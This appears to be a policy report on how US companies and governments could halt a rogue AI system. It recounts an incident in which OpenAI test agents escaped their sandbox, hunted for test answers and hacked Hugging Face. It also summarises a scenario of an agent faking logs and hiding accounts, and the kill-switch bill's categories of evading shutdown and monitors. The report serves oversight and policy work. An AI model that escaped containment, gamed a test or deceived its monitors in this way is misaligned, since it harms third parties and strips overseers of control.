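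Others drew the same conclusion about licensing. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argued in August that the government's process for reviewing new models before release was voluntary in name only. In October, Conner (2026) also called the result a de facto licensing system in the Lawfare article *The Many Open Questions*. A developer can legally skip the review, but it knows that the government might then block its model. Kessler told Congress that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". When the controls on Fable ended, Lutnick wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" it, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

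The system lacks features that a licensing law would normally provide, such as published criteria and a way to appeal. When Conner wrote, the administration had still not released its review framework, so it was unclear which models were covered and whether developers could share them with other governments. Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, blamed a lack of preparation. He said the government had not hired the experts it needed and was deciding what to approve through an "opaque, almost vibes-based system", PYMNTS reported.

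## Voluntary cooperation after the OpenAI and Hugging Face breach of July 2026

A month after the Commerce Department's order to Anthropic, two American companies dealt with AI agents that really had escaped their operator's control. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack computer systems. The test was supposed to be isolated from the internet, but the agents got online and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for developers. The two companies stopped the activity themselves. Hugging Face ended it on its own systems within days, but OpenAI kept running the agents for almost another week because nobody knew they were responsible for the breach.

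According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents were mainly looking for answers to the test. A research model that OpenAI never meant to release drove most of the attack, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained passwords and some private data. A letter from the Office of Representative Casar says that roughly 1,200 agents coordinated with one another and about 700 of them took part in the attack.

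The models themselves were still running on OpenAI's computers, so the company could stop them once it knew what they were doing.

### Who noticed and who stopped it

The date of the July 23 briefing comes from Reuters' *Trump tech adviser was briefed on OpenAI agent going rogue* (2026). The other dates below come from OpenAI's technical report, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) and excerpts from a later Hugging Face timeline.

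| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices agents using the internet without permission |
| June 27 | A security alert leads OpenAI's staff to the test; they advise that it can continue |
| July 5–7 | OpenAI takes a compromised internal system offline, then resumes its cybersecurity tests |
| July 9–13 | Agents attack Hugging Face, which shuts them out |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announces the intrusion without knowing who was behind it |
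| July 17 | OpenAI asks Hugging Face, as a customer, whether its own data is affected |
| July 19 | A new alert leads OpenAI to start stopping the test |
| July 20 | The two companies realize they are investigating the same intrusion |
| July 21 | OpenAI tells the public |
| July 23 | A White House official confirms that the president's technology adviser has had a briefing |
| July 25 | OpenAI stops all training and use of the research model |
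| July 29 | OpenAI finds and shuts down one more version from the same model family |

Hugging Face detected the intrusion through its own monitoring, which uses AI to flag suspicious events. The last attacker action it recovered was on Monday, July 13. In its announcement that Thursday, the company said it had detected the intrusion "earlier this week", so the agents had probably been inside for most of the weekend.

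Hugging Face could shut the agents out of its own systems, but it could not stop them at the source and did not know whom to ask. A company under attack is therefore often the first to know about it, but the least able to order a halt. From July 13 to July 19, the agents turned back to OpenAI's internal network and took over part of it.

The two security teams were in contact on July 17, three days before either understood that OpenAI was the source of the attack. They found out partly by luck. OpenAI had discovered Hugging Face passwords among the agents' files and asked the company to cancel them. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, points out that OpenAI learned it was the source when Hugging Face replied that it had already canceled them because of the attack. Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server during its investigation. OpenAI's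 report does not say when, but if it was before July 17, the companies could have made the connection on their first call.

OpenAI has acknowledged that it should have acted sooner on some of the early signs. The people in charge of its response on July 5 did not know what another team had seen in May. The company calculates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

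OpenAI took longer to stop the model than to stop the test. It began ending test runs soon after the alert on July 19, but didn't find the last version from that model family until ten days later. That version was getting little use, and OpenAI doesn't link it to any further attack. This happened even though OpenAI owned the model, controlled the servers and had every reason to be thorough, so a government asking several companies to stop every copy of a model should expect to miss some at first.

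### What the government knew, and when

Hugging Face had reported the intrusion to law enforcement by July 16 but did not say when or to which agencies. OpenAI's July 21 announcement and its August summary do not mention notifying the government. Reuters did not report when Michael Kratsios, the president's technology adviser, received his briefing, and the FBI declined to comment on July 23, according to *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?* (Combs, 2026).

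Some officials therefore knew of an intrusion by July 16, but they were very unlikely to have known of OpenAI's role before OpenAI discovered it on July 20. The White House may have learned of that role only a few hours before the public, or at the same time.

Members of Congress had to ask OpenAI for details. House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026) requested a briefing on July 31, and Senator Josh Hawley sent the company 16 questions in September. By then, two AI safety research organizations, METR and Redwood Research, had investigated, but Axios' *Scoop: OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach* (2026) described their work as incomplete and limited in scope. A letter from the Office of Senator Blumenthal (2026), citing The New York Times, criticized OpenAI for setting the terms of the investigation and providing data on only one week.

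On September 26, the Associated Press' *OpenAI Says Its Models Engaged With US Government Websites* (2026) reported that OpenAI's agents had also interacted with several government sites in unexpected ways. OpenAI was still reviewing how its agents had used the internet.

OpenAI may not have been legally required to report the breach. California, New York and Illinois require AI developers to report "critical safety incidents", which the three states define in the same way. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, explain that three of the four kinds of incident involve actual harm, such as injury or death. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behavior and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena think it is unclear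 whether the breach met every part of that definition.

A federal reporting rule for critical infrastructure has been under White House review since October 1, a year after its legal deadline. The rule might not cover a company like Hugging Face. It is also uncertain whether the breach would have met the thresholds for China's four-hour reporting deadline.

### How American companies can act without an order

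The most direct route is through the cloud company's standard contract, which usually lets it suspend a customer whose activity threatens others. Amazon's agreement, for example, allows immediate suspension if a customer's use poses a security risk to a third party. If an escaped model were running on a rented server, its victim could call the cloud company's abuse desk, which could close the account that day without a court order. But the company would have to believe the caller, and it could lose the customer if it decided wrongly.

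Companies can also help each other directly. OpenAI told JFrog, whose software OpenAI's agents had exploited, about the first flaw within about a day of investigating the July 5 alert. Such warnings are fast because security staff often know their counterparts at other companies and gain nothing from leaving a flaw unfixed.

Many industries have an information sharing and analysis center, a membership organization that circulates details of attacks. Banks and electric utilities have had them for more than two decades. Some leading AI developers also share information through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. In 2025, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed an agreement there to exchange information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities, but they did not promise to stop a model.

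The federal government's main meeting place for these companies is the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, set it up in 2021. Its first members included Amazon's cloud division, Google Cloud, Microsoft, AT&T, Verizon and Lumen, so a single call could bring together people who control many of the country's cloud accounts and network links. In 2024 the collaborative ran two exercises on AI incidents and used them to write a guide, published in January 2025, on what companies should report and how CISA would share it.

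The collaborative cannot compel private companies to act, and CISA's binding directives apply to civilian federal agencies. Neither OpenAI nor Hugging Face mentioned CISA in its July announcement, so it is unclear whether the collaborative played any part. Michael Daniel, who heads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that share threat information, said CISA was sending out fewer alerts because of staff and budget cuts, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026).

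### The voluntary framework of June 2026

President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI on June 2, about five weeks before the breach. It set up two voluntary arrangements. One is a clearinghouse in which the Treasury Department, AI companies and infrastructure operators coordinate to find and fix software flaws, according to the Congressional Black Caucus Foundation's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The other is the framework for reviewing new models before release. The order includes classified tests run by the National Security Agency, according to Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026).

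The White House showed companies the final framework at a meeting in early August but did not let them photograph or scan it, according to Axios' *Scoop: Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026). Participants have since had to rely largely on memory. Axios' sources said the document contained no process for publicly reporting incidents that a model causes before its release and did not specify how companies should contact the government. *Coleman's AI Policy Update (August 3–7, 2026)* says the framework excludes open models, which anyone can download.

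The clearinghouse might have helped fix the flaws that the agents exploited. The review would probably have been less useful, because it happens shortly before a model's release and OpenAI never planned to release the model that drove the attack. Companies often test their most capable models with fewer safeguards than their public products have, so a review tied to release comes too late to prevent an escape during testing.

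An emergency framework would need a phone line staffed at night, a list of the people at each company who can stop a model, and an agreed standard of evidence. The secret text may include some of these, but a company relying on its memory of what it saw in August would be slower to use them.

### Legal protection for sharing information

A company that warns others about an attack takes some legal risk, because its customers might sue over data it passes on and a regulator might use the warning against it. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 reduces these risks by shielding companies from certain lawsuits and from antitrust claims when they share threat information with each other or the government. According to Mayer Brown's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Lapses* (2025), the act also limits public disclosure of the information and regulators' use of it.

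The law is in force in early December 2026 but will expire on December 11 unless Congress acts (DiMolfetta, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*, 2026). It has lapsed twice, for six weeks from October 1, 2025 and for three days from January 31, 2026 (Bureaucracy Times, *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice*, 2026). It was therefore in force during the July breach. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, has blocked a long renewal because he wants it to bar officials from pressuring social media companies over speech.

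The lapses seem to have done limited damage. Daniel told Roll Call he had not seen "too much change" in sharing, though the uncertainty may have discouraged new organizations from starting. He represents companies that already share information and know each other, so the effect on a small AI developer without those contacts could be larger. In November, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, reported experts' concern that uncertainty about liability makes companies reluctant to share information about AI tools.

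The 2015 law would help less with an actual halt, because its immunity from lawsuits covers monitoring networks and sharing information about threats. If a cloud company acts on a warning and suspends the wrong customer, the customer can still sue for its losses, and the company has to rely on its contract. A formal government order would give the company a better defense, which is one reason a cooperative company might still ask for one.

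### Whether competitors may agree to stop

American antitrust law prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrict competition, and an agreement between rivals to offer less of a product is among the most suspect. This worries AI companies because a halt might require several of them to act together. Whether a joint halt is legal would depend mostly on what the companies agree to stop.

- A cloud company that suspends an account on its own decision has not agreed anything with a rival, so this part of the law does not apply.
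- Several cloud companies that block one escaped model are helping each other deal with a cyber threat. The 2015 law exempts such assistance from antitrust claims, and a court would probably find it reasonable anyway.
- AI developers that agree to stop training large models for three months are limiting competition across their industry. The 2015 law states that it does not permit boycotts or the division of markets, and it would be hard to describe such a pause as sharing threat information.

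Safety might not be a sufficient antitrust defense for a long pause. In 1978, the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned its members from competitive bidding. The society argued that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings, but the Court refused to accept that competition itself was dangerous. AI developers could argue that their case differs because the threat is immediate and the pause is temporary, but without a precedent on AI, they would be taking a legal risk.

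The government can remove much of the risk. Under the Defense Production Act of 1950, it can sponsor voluntary agreements between competitors and give participants a defense against antitrust claims. An agreement about AI would have to be ready before the emergency. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used the act during the Covid-19 pandemic so that companies could coordinate medical supplies, but that agreement took effect in August 2020, five months after the national emergency began.

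### The Conficker Working Group

Competitors worked together without an order against Conficker, the worm that Perez cites as a precedent. It began spreading in November 2008 through a flaw in Windows that Microsoft had repaired a month earlier, and infected millions of machines whose owners had not installed the repair. Every day, the infected machines calculated a list of 250 web addresses and checked them for instructions. The worm accepted only instructions that its creators had digitally signed, so an outsider who registered one of those addresses could not take control of the machines, but could keep the creators from using that address.

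Researchers worked out how the worm calculated the addresses, so they could predict them and register them first. A few registered addresses at their own expense. On February 12, 2009, almost twelve weeks after the worm appeared, Microsoft announced a formal group. It included the security companies Symantec and F-Secure, university researchers, and ICANN, the nonprofit that coordinates web addresses worldwide. Several address registries also joined, including China's state-backed CNNIC.

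The worm's creators responded with a version that, starting on April 1, would choose from 50,000 addresses a day across more than a hundred national domains such as .uk. The group had about three weeks to persuade registries around the world to block these addresses, and most agreed. It could work much faster in March than in the winter because it already had the contacts, and blocking an address nobody used cost a registry almost nothing.

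This kept the creators from using web addresses to command most of the infected machines. But the new version could also pass instructions directly from one machine to another. In April, the creators used this to install programs that sent spam and sold fake antivirus software.

The group also failed to clean the infected machines. Normally only the owners could do that, and many of them either ran unlicensed copies of Windows without updates or did not know they had a problem. Internet providers could see which customers were infected, but contacting them cost money and brought in no revenue. Removing the worm remotely would have broken computer-crime laws in many countries. The researchers Hadi Asghari, Michael Ciere and Michel van Eeten found that about a million machines were still infected six years later and that national cleanup programs had made no visible difference.

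The Conficker group would be a good model for blocking an escaped AI system's access to websites, cloud accounts or payments, but a poor one for finding copies on machines that belong to many people. Also, a computer infected with Conficker was mostly harmless if it could not receive instructions, whereas an AI system might keep working without any.

### When voluntary action is fast

Voluntary action was fastest when each company could see the harm and had little to lose by stopping it. Hugging Face closed the holes in its systems within days because it was protecting itself. OpenAI stopped its test once it knew that its agents were the source of the breach. The test earned no revenue, and stopping it interrupted no customer's work. The registries in the Conficker case also gave up almost nothing.

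Prior arrangements also save time. When Hugging Face tried to analyze the attack with commercial AI models, the models' safeguards blocked its requests because they could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, and ran it on its own servers. OpenAI later gave Hugging Face access through a program for vetted defenders. If Hugging Face had joined earlier, it might have avoided the delay.

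Doubt about the facts delays action even within a single company. OpenAI's staff had traced the suspicious activity to the test on June 27 and let it continue. The company has since told its staff to pause an activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. Putting the burden of proof on those who want to continue is sensible when a pause does little harm, but a cloud company would be much less willing to apply the same rule to a hospital's or a bank's account.

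Developers are harder to persuade when a voluntary halt would hurt their business, though it is possible. OpenAI paused part of the training of its upcoming models after the breach, and in late August its largest planned run of that kind was still on hold. The pause caused delays but did not interrupt service to customers, and OpenAI was under heavy public pressure. Anthropic had turned down the White House's request in June, when it doubted the evidence and would have been the only company to lose a leading product. A request to several developers at once would be easier to accept, since none would lose customers to the others, but a joint halt of this kind also raises the hardest antitrust questions.

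Fear of punishment could also make the next company slower to come forward. After its disclosure, OpenAI faced a Senate investigation, a letter suggesting that its agents' actions might be a federal crime, and the AI Kill Switch Act, a bill that two House members proposed within days, according to the Office of Representative Ted Lieu's *White House monitors OpenAI's rogue AI incident*. Much of that scrutiny was reasonable. OpenAI could not have kept its role secret for long, because Hugging Face had already announced the attack and held evidence pointing to OpenAI. A company whose escaped model had not yet attacked anyone would have more to gain by staying quiet while it tried to fix the problem alone.

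## US legal powers to cut a data center's electricity and network links

If a company cannot or will not stop its own AI system, the US government could try to cut off the electricity. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a white paper from Brown University's Climate Solutions Lab, concludes that neither federal nor state officials could legally do this quickly. The paper is mostly right about electricity law, which is meant to keep power flowing. But officials have other ways to stop servers in a known building, and a search warrant is probably the fastest.

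### Six steps from monitoring to a power cut

The paper arranges the possible responses as a ladder. Cutting power comes last because it is the costliest and least precise.

| Step | Who acts | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Detection and monitoring | Developer, or the company using the model | The system hides its activity, or nobody is watching closely enough |
| 2. Voluntary network disconnection, canceling passwords | Developer, cloud company | The agent has accounts that nobody knows about |
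| 3. Shutting down the model | Developer | Copies are running on machines the developer does not control |
| 4. Shutting down the building | Data-center operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised |
| 5. Forced network disconnection | Network companies, internet exchanges, colocation landlord | One missed connection is enough, and the legal powers are untested or unsuitable |
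| 6. Cutting grid power | Utility, grid operator, government | Backup power keeps the site running, or the agent uses compute abroad |

Officials would need the last step only if the earlier ones had failed, which Colgan and colleagues say could happen in four ways. The developer might refuse to act for commercial or legal reasons, or have no means of stopping the system. The system might have turned the developer's passwords and monitoring against the developer. Or people might not agree quickly enough that they had lost control. A capable system could cause all four by deceiving or threatening the people in charge, so they could easily happen together.

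The paper's example is an agent that a mid-sized company has adapted for commercial cyber operations. The company licensed the underlying model from a leading developer and runs it in leased colocation space. The license limits what the company may build and sell, but gives the developer no control over the finished agent. Over several weeks, the agent breaks into a few hundred organizations, including utilities and hospitals, and extracts payments disguised as consulting fees. It also creates new accounts under the company's billing details, so nobody has a complete list of them. The company's monitoring doesn't detect any of this because the agent supplies false logs.

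According to the paper, a power cut would be most useful against a dangerous agent whose hardware investigators can find, but is unlikely to work on a system that can move to other machines faster than officials can detect it and issue an order. That limits its use to a fairly narrow range of cases, because an agent with hundreds of hidden accounts might well use one to rent a server elsewhere.

The example also depends on the colocation company being reluctant to act. The company can switch off a tenant's racks itself, and it probably would if the FBI showed it good evidence, unless it was more afraid of a lawsuit from the tenant.

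### Why servers keep running after a grid cut

The paper identifies five ways a shutdown order could fail, including trouble finding the agent's hardware, backup power at the site, and uncertainty about the law and the institutions involved. The hardware could be hard to find because a finished model can run in a small building.

Backup power is the most concrete of these problems, because it can keep a data center running after its grid electricity is cut. A typical data center has batteries that last a few minutes while diesel generators start, and enough fuel for a day or two. Many operators also have contracts for more fuel deliveries.

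Colgan and colleagues point to two recent events in which backup power kept data centers running after they lost their grid connection. The best-documented case of this kind was in northern Virginia on July 10, 2024, when a failed component on a high-voltage line caused six voltage disturbances in 82 seconds. Protective equipment switched about 60 data centers to their own power, removing about 1,500 megawatts of demand from the grid. Many stayed on backup until staff reconnected them by hand. A similar disturbance in the area in February 2025 reportedly removed about 1,800 megawatts.

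A grid cut alone could therefore give an escaped model a day or more to copy itself elsewhere. Officials would have to cut the network links first or send someone into the building. Many server rooms have an emergency switch that disconnects both the grid supply and the batteries, but someone usually has to be there to press it.

### The powers officials might try

No federal law gives an official a general power to switch off a dangerous computer. The table lists the existing powers that come closest.

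| Power | Whom it binds | What triggers it | Closest use so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Power Act, section 202(c) | Grid operators, power plants, owners of backup generators | A shortage of electricity, a sudden rise in demand or "other causes" | Orders in 2026 covering data centers' backup generators |
| Grid security emergency order | Owners, operators and users of critical grid equipment | The president's written finding that an attack or solar storm threatens the grid | None known |
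| Communications Act, section 706 | Owners of wired and radio networks | For wired networks, a proclaimed war or threat of war | Control and closure of radio stations in the Second World War |
| Defense Production Act | Companies in general | A national-defense need for goods or services | Orders for ventilators in 2020 |
| International Emergency Economic Powers Act | Anyone under US jurisdiction | A declared emergency over a threat from abroad | Bans on TikTok and WeChat in 2020, which judges blocked |
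| Court injunction | The parties to a case and people knowingly working with them | A legal claim and a threat of irreparable harm | Seizure of a botnet's servers in 2011 |

### Emergency orders to the grid

The energy secretary can issue an order under section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act within hours. PJM Interconnection manages the grid in all or part of 13 states and the District of Columbia, including northern Virginia. According to the Department of Energy's *Federal Power Act Section 202(c)* (2026), PJM applied on January 26, during a winter storm, for authority over backup generators at data centers. Energy Secretary Chris Wright signed *Order No. 202-26-06* (2026) at 6:58 that evening. In September, the department answered a similar request the day it was made. Less urgent requests take longer. PJM applied on October 23 to keep running a Maryland power plant unit, and the new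 order took effect on November 18, according to the department's *Energy Secretary Acts to Protect Mid-Atlantic Grid* (2026).

But these orders keep computers running. The law lets the secretary require the "generation, delivery, interchange, or transmission of electric energy", but does not mention withholding it. During a heat wave in July, the Department of Energy's *PJM Interconnection, L.L.C. Order No. 202-26-33A Regarding Backup Generation Resources* (2026) let PJM direct data centers to use their own generators as a last resort before other customers lost power. PJM nearly had to give that direction on the evening of July 2, under an earlier version of the order. A data center that complied would draw less power from the grid and keep computing.

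Government lawyers could argue that "other causes" includes an AI emergency. They would still have to show that a power to make companies supply electricity also lets the government make them stop supplying it.

In August, the regional grid operator PJM proposed that utilities reduce or transfer data centers' demand before cutting off households, but said it had no authority to curtail the sites and would need the states' cooperation, according to Slashdot. A regional grid operator also cannot write the service contract between a utility and a data center, as War on the Rocks points out. Those contracts and state rules usually let a utility disconnect a customer immediately if its equipment is dangerous or disturbs the grid, but an AI agent attacking hospitals through the internet would meet neither condition. Electricity law in general was not designed for a computing facility that could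 suddenly endanger people thousands of miles away, according to Heatmap News' *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue AI* (2026).

A grid security emergency order would fit better if the agent attacked the grid. Congress created this power in 2015. Once the president identifies the emergency in writing, the energy secretary can order, without a hearing, whatever measures he judges necessary to protect critical grid equipment. Each order can last up to 15 days.

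In the paper's example, the agent has broken into utilities, so the president might find that the grid is in imminent danger. Lawyers would then have to decide whether a program that nobody controls can commit a "malicious act", the law's term for a cyberattack. They might also dispute whether a data center is a "user" of critical grid equipment, though the secretary could avoid that question by addressing the order to the utility. This power would not apply if the agent had attacked only hospitals.

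Local officials may also have a less discussed power to disconnect a data center. Model building codes, which most of the country has adopted in some form, let a building official have a site's utilities disconnected to remove an immediate hazard to life or property. This power is meant for dangers such as gas leaks and bad wiring, so a utility could reasonably refuse to cut off a physically safe data center. However, utilities already know how to carry out the procedure.

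### Orders to the network companies

Section 706 of the Communications Act lets the president close wire communication facilities after proclaiming a war or a threat of war. These facilities would probably include a data center's fiber lines. The section's radio powers also apply in other national emergencies, but a large data center relies on fiber.

Whether the president could use section 706 might therefore depend on whom officials blamed. A Chinese cyberattack could count as a threat of war, but an AI agent that escaped from an American company probably would not. In RAND's exercise, the players had to choose a response before they knew which they faced.

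American authorities have cut off communications without invoking section 706. After the London bombings of July 2005, they turned off mobile phone service in four New York tunnels because they feared someone would detonate a bomb by phone. The following year the federal government adopted Standard Operating Procedure 303, under which a national coordination center checks whether a proposed shutdown is necessary and then contacts the carriers. Because SOP 303 covers mobile networks, an order to cut a data center's fiber would need a new procedure. SOP 303 does show that carriers and the government can agree in advance on whom to call and how to confirm that a request is real.

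Regulators can also revoke a carrier's license, but the process is too slow for an emergency halt. The Federal Communications Commission revoked the license of China Telecom's American subsidiary in October 2021, a year and a half after opening the case, and then gave the company 60 days to stop service.

### Defense production and economic emergencies

The Defense Production Act lets the president put the government's orders ahead of other customers' and allocate materials, services and facilities for national defense. President Trump used it in 2020 to make General Motors produce ventilators. In 2023 President Biden used its information-gathering powers to make AI developers report on their largest training runs. Trump ended that requirement in January 2025.

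Neither use involved stopping anything. An official might use the act in a new way by ordering a colocation company to hand over an entire hall for government work, which would push out the tenant running the agent. The act protects companies from damages claims when they comply with an order, which would reassure a company worried about liability. But the company could object that the government did not want the computing and was using the order only to disguise a shutdown.

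The International Emergency Economic Powers Act is better suited to stopping activity, because it lets the president block property and prohibit transactions in which a foreign country or national has an interest. He must first declare an emergency over a threat that comes wholly or substantially from outside the United States. Such a declaration would be plausible for a Chinese model or a foreign customer, but hard to justify for an American company's agent running in Virginia.

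Courts have also limited this power. In 2020 the Trump administration used it to ban the Chinese apps TikTok and WeChat, and judges blocked both bans before they took effect. Opponents had time to sue because the government had announced the bans weeks in advance. An order to switch off a server immediately would leave no time to sue before it took effect.

### Court orders and search warrants

Colgan and colleagues think the courts are the realistic route if private firms will not act. Someone with a legal claim, such as a hospital the agent has broken into, could ask a federal judge for a temporary restraining order. The judge can grant one without hearing the other side if the harm is immediate and irreparable. The order lasts up to 14 days unless the judge extends it.

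Microsoft used a lawsuit in this way against Rustock, a botnet that sent billions of spam messages a day. It sued under seal in February 2011, and on March 16, with a court's permission and US marshals present, its staff seized servers from hosting companies in seven American cities. The botnet stopped sending spam almost at once. This is the closest American precedent for stopping one harmful program at many hosting companies at the same time, but Microsoft had spent months investigating and needed about five more weeks after filing its suit. Rustock's owners also did not know about the planned seizure, whereas an AI agent with access to a company's email might find out.

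A court can also order help from a company that has done nothing wrong. In 1977 the Supreme Court upheld an order requiring New York Telephone to help the FBI record the numbers dialed from two phones, and a judge might apply the same reasoning to an electric utility. But a company can contest such an order, as Apple did in 2016 when it was told to help unlock a dead terrorist's iPhone. The dispute was still going six weeks later, when the FBI got into the phone without Apple's help.

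A search warrant avoids much of this delay. Federal agents can apply to a judge by telephone, at night if necessary, for permission to seize computers used in a crime, and they do not need the landlord's agreement. In June 2011 the FBI removed servers from a hosting company's space in a data center in Reston, Virginia, which also took several unrelated websites offline. Backup power could not keep the servers running because agents had physically removed them.

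The agent in the paper's example appears to be hacking and extorting money, so investigators should have little trouble persuading a judge that a crime has probably occurred. The defense might argue that there was no crime if investigators already knew that no human had intended the attacks, but they would be unlikely to know this in the first hours. Investigators would still need to trace the agent, write down their evidence and get a team to the building. With preparation, this might take less than a day once they had an address.

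The paper's conclusion therefore holds for grid power, but it is too pessimistic if it implies that officials could not lawfully stop the computers. A warrant would work much less well against copies in dozens of buildings, because agents would have to enter them all at about the same time.

### The Texas law on large electricity users

Texas has come closest to creating a way to shut off power to data centers. Senate Bill 6, which Governor Greg Abbott signed in June 2025, requires large users without a critical function to accept power cuts during "firm load shed", when the grid operator disconnects customers because supply cannot meet demand, according to Utility Dive. A separate voluntary program lets users of 75 megawatts or more reduce their demand or switch to backup generators when utilities ask.

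The law also requires utilities to have procedures for curtailing large users and to install any technology they need to do so, according to the law firm Pillsbury, but only for connections made after December 31, 2025. Data centers that were already online, including most of those now running AI in Texas, are not covered.

The state's utility commission interpreted the power broadly in July 2026, when it decided the first case about a data center that shares a site with a power plant. The commission can order emergency cuts larger than the plant's capacity, according to White & Case's *PUCT affirms curtailment authority over co-located data centers*. A data center with a private generator next door can therefore still face a deeper cut in its grid supply.

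But legislators wrote the law to keep homes heated. According to The Spokesman-Review, State Senator Phil King, who co-wrote it, said Texas must never risk another Uri, the 2021 winter storm in which more than 200 people died. A dangerous AI system running on a mild day with plenty of electricity would not trigger the law. The law also allows a data center to keep computing on its own generators, because that relieves the grid as much as shutting down does.

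The equipment could still be useful for an emergency halt, because a utility that can disconnect a data center remotely during a winter storm can do so on any other day. The legislature could authorize disconnection in an AI emergency without requiring new equipment. Texas would also need a rule about backup generators and someone with the authority to decide when an AI system is dangerous enough to shut down.

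### Acting first and going to court later

Someone could object that these laws would matter little in a grave emergency. If an AI system were about to kill thousands of people, the president would order the power off, the utility would probably comply, and lawyers would argue afterward about whether the order was legal.

A government order can take effect before a court rules it unlawful. In April 1952 President Truman seized most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. The Supreme Court ruled almost eight weeks later that he had no authority to do so. An emergency halt might need only a few days. The Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic in June 2026 also rested on a doubtful reading of export law, and Anthropic obeyed it the same evening.

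The current administration has also stretched its electricity powers. *The President and the Power Grid* (Klass and Owen, 2026) describes how Trump directed the Department of Energy to use authority meant for wartime and sudden emergencies to keep utilities from retiring old coal plants. An administration that reads emergency law this broadly would probably not see the wording of section 202(c) as an obstacle to disconnecting a rogue AI system.

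Colgan and colleagues set aside civilizational emergencies because officials might quickly disregard legal and organizational obstacles in those cases. They focus on moderately dangerous systems, such as an agent extorting hospitals, where people disagree about how serious the threat is and a cautious lawyer can delay a decision for days.

This is a reasonable choice, because a first emergency may well look more like the hospital case than the end of the world. But it makes the paper's conclusion less general than it sounds, because the legal obstacles are greatest when the danger is moderate or unclear. They would shrink as officials became more certain of the danger, but they would not disappear. A president can ignore a lawsuit for a few days, but he needs a utility engineer to open the circuit breakers, and the engineer's employer may want written protection from liability before cutting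 off a large customer. Even if the utility complied at once, the data center's backup generators would keep running.

Colgan and colleagues criticize current proposals for new shutdown powers for focusing on who should decide to stop a system and neglecting how to carry out that decision.

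## The AI Kill Switch Act and California's executive order

The United States has no law specifically for shutting down a dangerous AI system, but two proposals from 2026 would create one. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill in the House of Representatives, would let the secretary of homeland security order a shutdown. Recommendations that California Governor Gavin Newsom requested in September would give the state a similar power. Both proposals focus on the companies that build or sell AI models. They would make it easier to stop a model that its developer still controls, but would probably not help much in stopping a copy running on someone else's servers.

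### What H.R. 9917 would require of companies

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) as H.R. 9917 on July 23. The bill would require a company to keep the technical ability to stop a model from producing answers, cut off its users, suspend a particular account or pattern of use, and shut the whole system down. The homeland security secretary, acting through the director of CISA, would have 90 days after the bill became law to write the detailed rules. The secretary would also have to consider milder measures, such as slowing a model, disabling one of its capabilities, or moving customers to an earlier version.

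The duty applies only if the system and the company are both large enough. Developing the system must have taken computing power worth more than $100 million at current US cloud prices. The company must offer the system to others and, together with its affiliates, have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. A company that did not develop the system, such as a cloud company that resells it, could also qualify. Systems offered only for personal, academic or noncommercial use are exempt.

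A new model has no revenue from the previous year, so Fable would be outside the law until at least January 2027 if officials applied the revenue test to each model separately. The sponsors are very unlikely to have wanted to exempt the newest models, and the secretary could fix this by counting revenue from all of a company's large models. The bill requires the secretary to update both definitions every year.

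A company would have 15 days to report an incident after learning of it, which is far too long when a model needs to be halted in an emergency. A model that sets up a new copy every six hours could go through 60 rounds of copying before the report was due.

### When and how the secretary could order a shutdown

The secretary could issue an order after any of four kinds of incident:

- The system interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
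- It does something its developer or operator did not intend, and this kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
- It hides a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- It pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, for example by changing its own safety restrictions or obtaining its own weights without permission.

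None of these counts if it happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means attacking a system in a controlled environment to find its flaws.

An incident does not have to be serious to qualify. A model that hid one harmless action from its monitors would meet the third definition, though the order would have to be proportionate. A more important limit is that the secretary must determine that an incident "has occurred". The bill would therefore not let the secretary act on a risk alone, however credible, although Congressman Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026) describes a power over systems that "can cause catastrophic harm".

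The bill would not have supported the Commerce Department's June 12 order to Anthropic, because a jailbreak is not one of the four kinds of incident it covers. Officials would still have had to rely on export law. The sponsors nevertheless cited the episode when they introduced the bill, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Seeks DHS Authority to Throttle Rogue AI Systems*.

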